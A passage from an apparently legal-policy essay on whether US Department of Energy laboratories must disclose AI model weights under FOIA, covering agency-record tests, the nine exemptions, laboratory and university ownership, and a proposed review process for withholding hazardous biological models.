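DOE's better argument would be Orrick's second one, that a research tool does not show how the government works. Courts had used similar reasoning to refuse requests for databases. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit held that a government database of medical research references was not the kind of record Congress had in mind. In *Baizer v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (1995), the judge refused a request for an electronic collection of Supreme Court decisions because it gave no insight into the Air Force's own decisions.

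Software has counted as a record when an agency relied on it. In a 1993 case, a court held that disclosure rules covered a program needed to understand the data in a government health study. A genome model that a laboratory offers to outside biologists resembles the research database, while a model that DOE uses to choose which grants to fund resembles the health study's program. The genome model could move into the second category if officials began using it to make decisions.

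Other courts could reject this argument. Orrick's decision does not bind them, and he acknowledged that judges, not Congress, had created the requirement that a record shed light on the agency. DOE's own appeals office was also unsure how to apply the law to software in *Case No. VFA-0254*, where it could not determine whether a requested program was a record and sent the question back for further investigation.

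### What the exemptions would cover

If a court did treat the weights as an agency record, DOE would have to disclose them unless one of the Act's nine exemptions applied. Five are worth considering:

| Exemption | Would it protect a model's weights? |
|---|---|
| 1: classified information | Yes, if an official had properly classified them |
| 3: information that another statute protects | Yes for Restricted Data and UCNI, and for up to five years for protected CRADA results |
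| 4: confidential business information | Probably for a company's weights, doubtful for a model held back for safety |
| 6: personal privacy | Perhaps, if the model could reveal people's genomes |
| 7: law enforcement records | No, unless someone compiled them for law enforcement |

Exemption 4 has become easier to use since Gilmore's case because the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm in 2019. Business information can now qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. But the information must still be commercial or financial, and it must come from someone outside the government, which would be difficult to show for weights that federal employees trained at NASA or NIH.

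None of FOIA's nine exemptions protects unclassified information just because it is dangerous. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold maps showing how far explosions at a munitions depot in Washington State might reach. The justices suggested that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for a new exemption. Marking a file as CUI would not protect it, because the label is not an exemption.

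A laboratory that keeps a hazardous biological model unclassified therefore risks having to release the weights in response to an information request. DOE could reduce that risk by classifying the weights after a request arrives, which Executive Order 13526 allows if a senior official takes part and the information is not already public. But the official would need evidence of the likely damage, and scientists without clearances would lose their hosted access to the model. Congress could make classification unnecessary by exempting weights that fail a defined safety test from disclosure, with an expiry date for each decision.

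### The example model and the university's claim to publish

Suppose the national laboratory trained the example model on its own machines under its DOE contract. The government owns the weights. To publish them as open-source software, the laboratory has to notify the DOE programme that paid for the work and may also need the university's consent, depending on their agreement. The laboratory can keep them unpublished without anyone's permission, though DOE can order it to hand over a copy.

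The university's claim depends on whether it was funded by a federal grant or by a subcontract from the laboratory. Universities usually keep ownership of grant-funded work, so one that trained its own copy with a grant could normally publish the weights, subject to the terms on the controlled data. If the university was a subcontractor, the laboratory's contract requires the laboratory to secure rights for the government, and the university might need approval before asserting copyright in software.

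Joint work is harder to withhold. Under ordinary copyright law, each co-owner can let others use a work without asking the other owner. If weights are subject to copyright and the partners wrote no agreement about them, the university might be able to publish the model over the laboratory's objection. A guide from the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, advises institutions to identify their rights in data and software at the proposal stage, because terms vary from one award to another. For the example project, that means the partners would agree in advance on who receives the weights as well as who owns them.

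Under the laboratory clause, a student who writes an unclassified graduate thesis owns its copyright, so the student could publish a description of the model and its results. The copyright would not cover the weights, and examiners might need hosted access to check the results.

A FOIA request to DOE would probably not cover a copy that only the university held. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided that a private grantee's data are not agency records unless the agency has obtained them. But a state university may have to answer requests under its state's public-records law, and those laws differ in how well they protect unpublished research. Even if DOE withheld the laboratory's copy, a requester could potentially obtain a partner university's copy under state law.

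### A fast decision that nobody has to explain

A laboratory can withhold a model quickly. If testers report on a Friday that the model gives dangerous help, the director can cancel Monday's release with an email, whereas the H5N1 review took weeks. Since nobody can recall published weights, a director is right to act on weak evidence at first.

Weak evidence justifies withholding a model less after a year than it did at first. An official who classifies information has to describe the expected damage and set an end date, but a laboratory that simply doesn't release a model has no general duty to do either. The laboratory might be worried about misuse, but it might also be hiding poor performance, protecting a lead over another laboratory, or waiting for an approval that no one wants to sign. Managers have reason to delay, since people would blame them for a harmful release but would rarely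 notice if withholding the model prevented a discovery.

FOIA gives outsiders a partial check on withholding. The weights may not be an agency record, but DOE's test reports and memoranda about releasing them are much more likely to qualify, because they show how the department reached its decision. However, Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision. If the laboratory never made a formal decision, there may be no final document to request.

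DOE could still let a laboratory withhold weights quickly, on its own authority, for, say, 90 days. To withhold them for longer, the laboratory would have to record its reason, the tests supporting it and the evidence that would lead it to release them. Someone outside the funding programme would review the record every year. If the laboratory missed a review, the case should go to a more senior official. The weights should not be published automatically, because a missed review doesn't show that the model is safe.

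Outsiders would also need to know that the model exists. The laboratory contract already lets OSTI announce software that people must obtain from its owner. OSTI could announce each withheld model in the same way, unless the description itself was sensitive. A biologist who found the announcement could apply for hosted access, and a sceptic would know which test reports to request.
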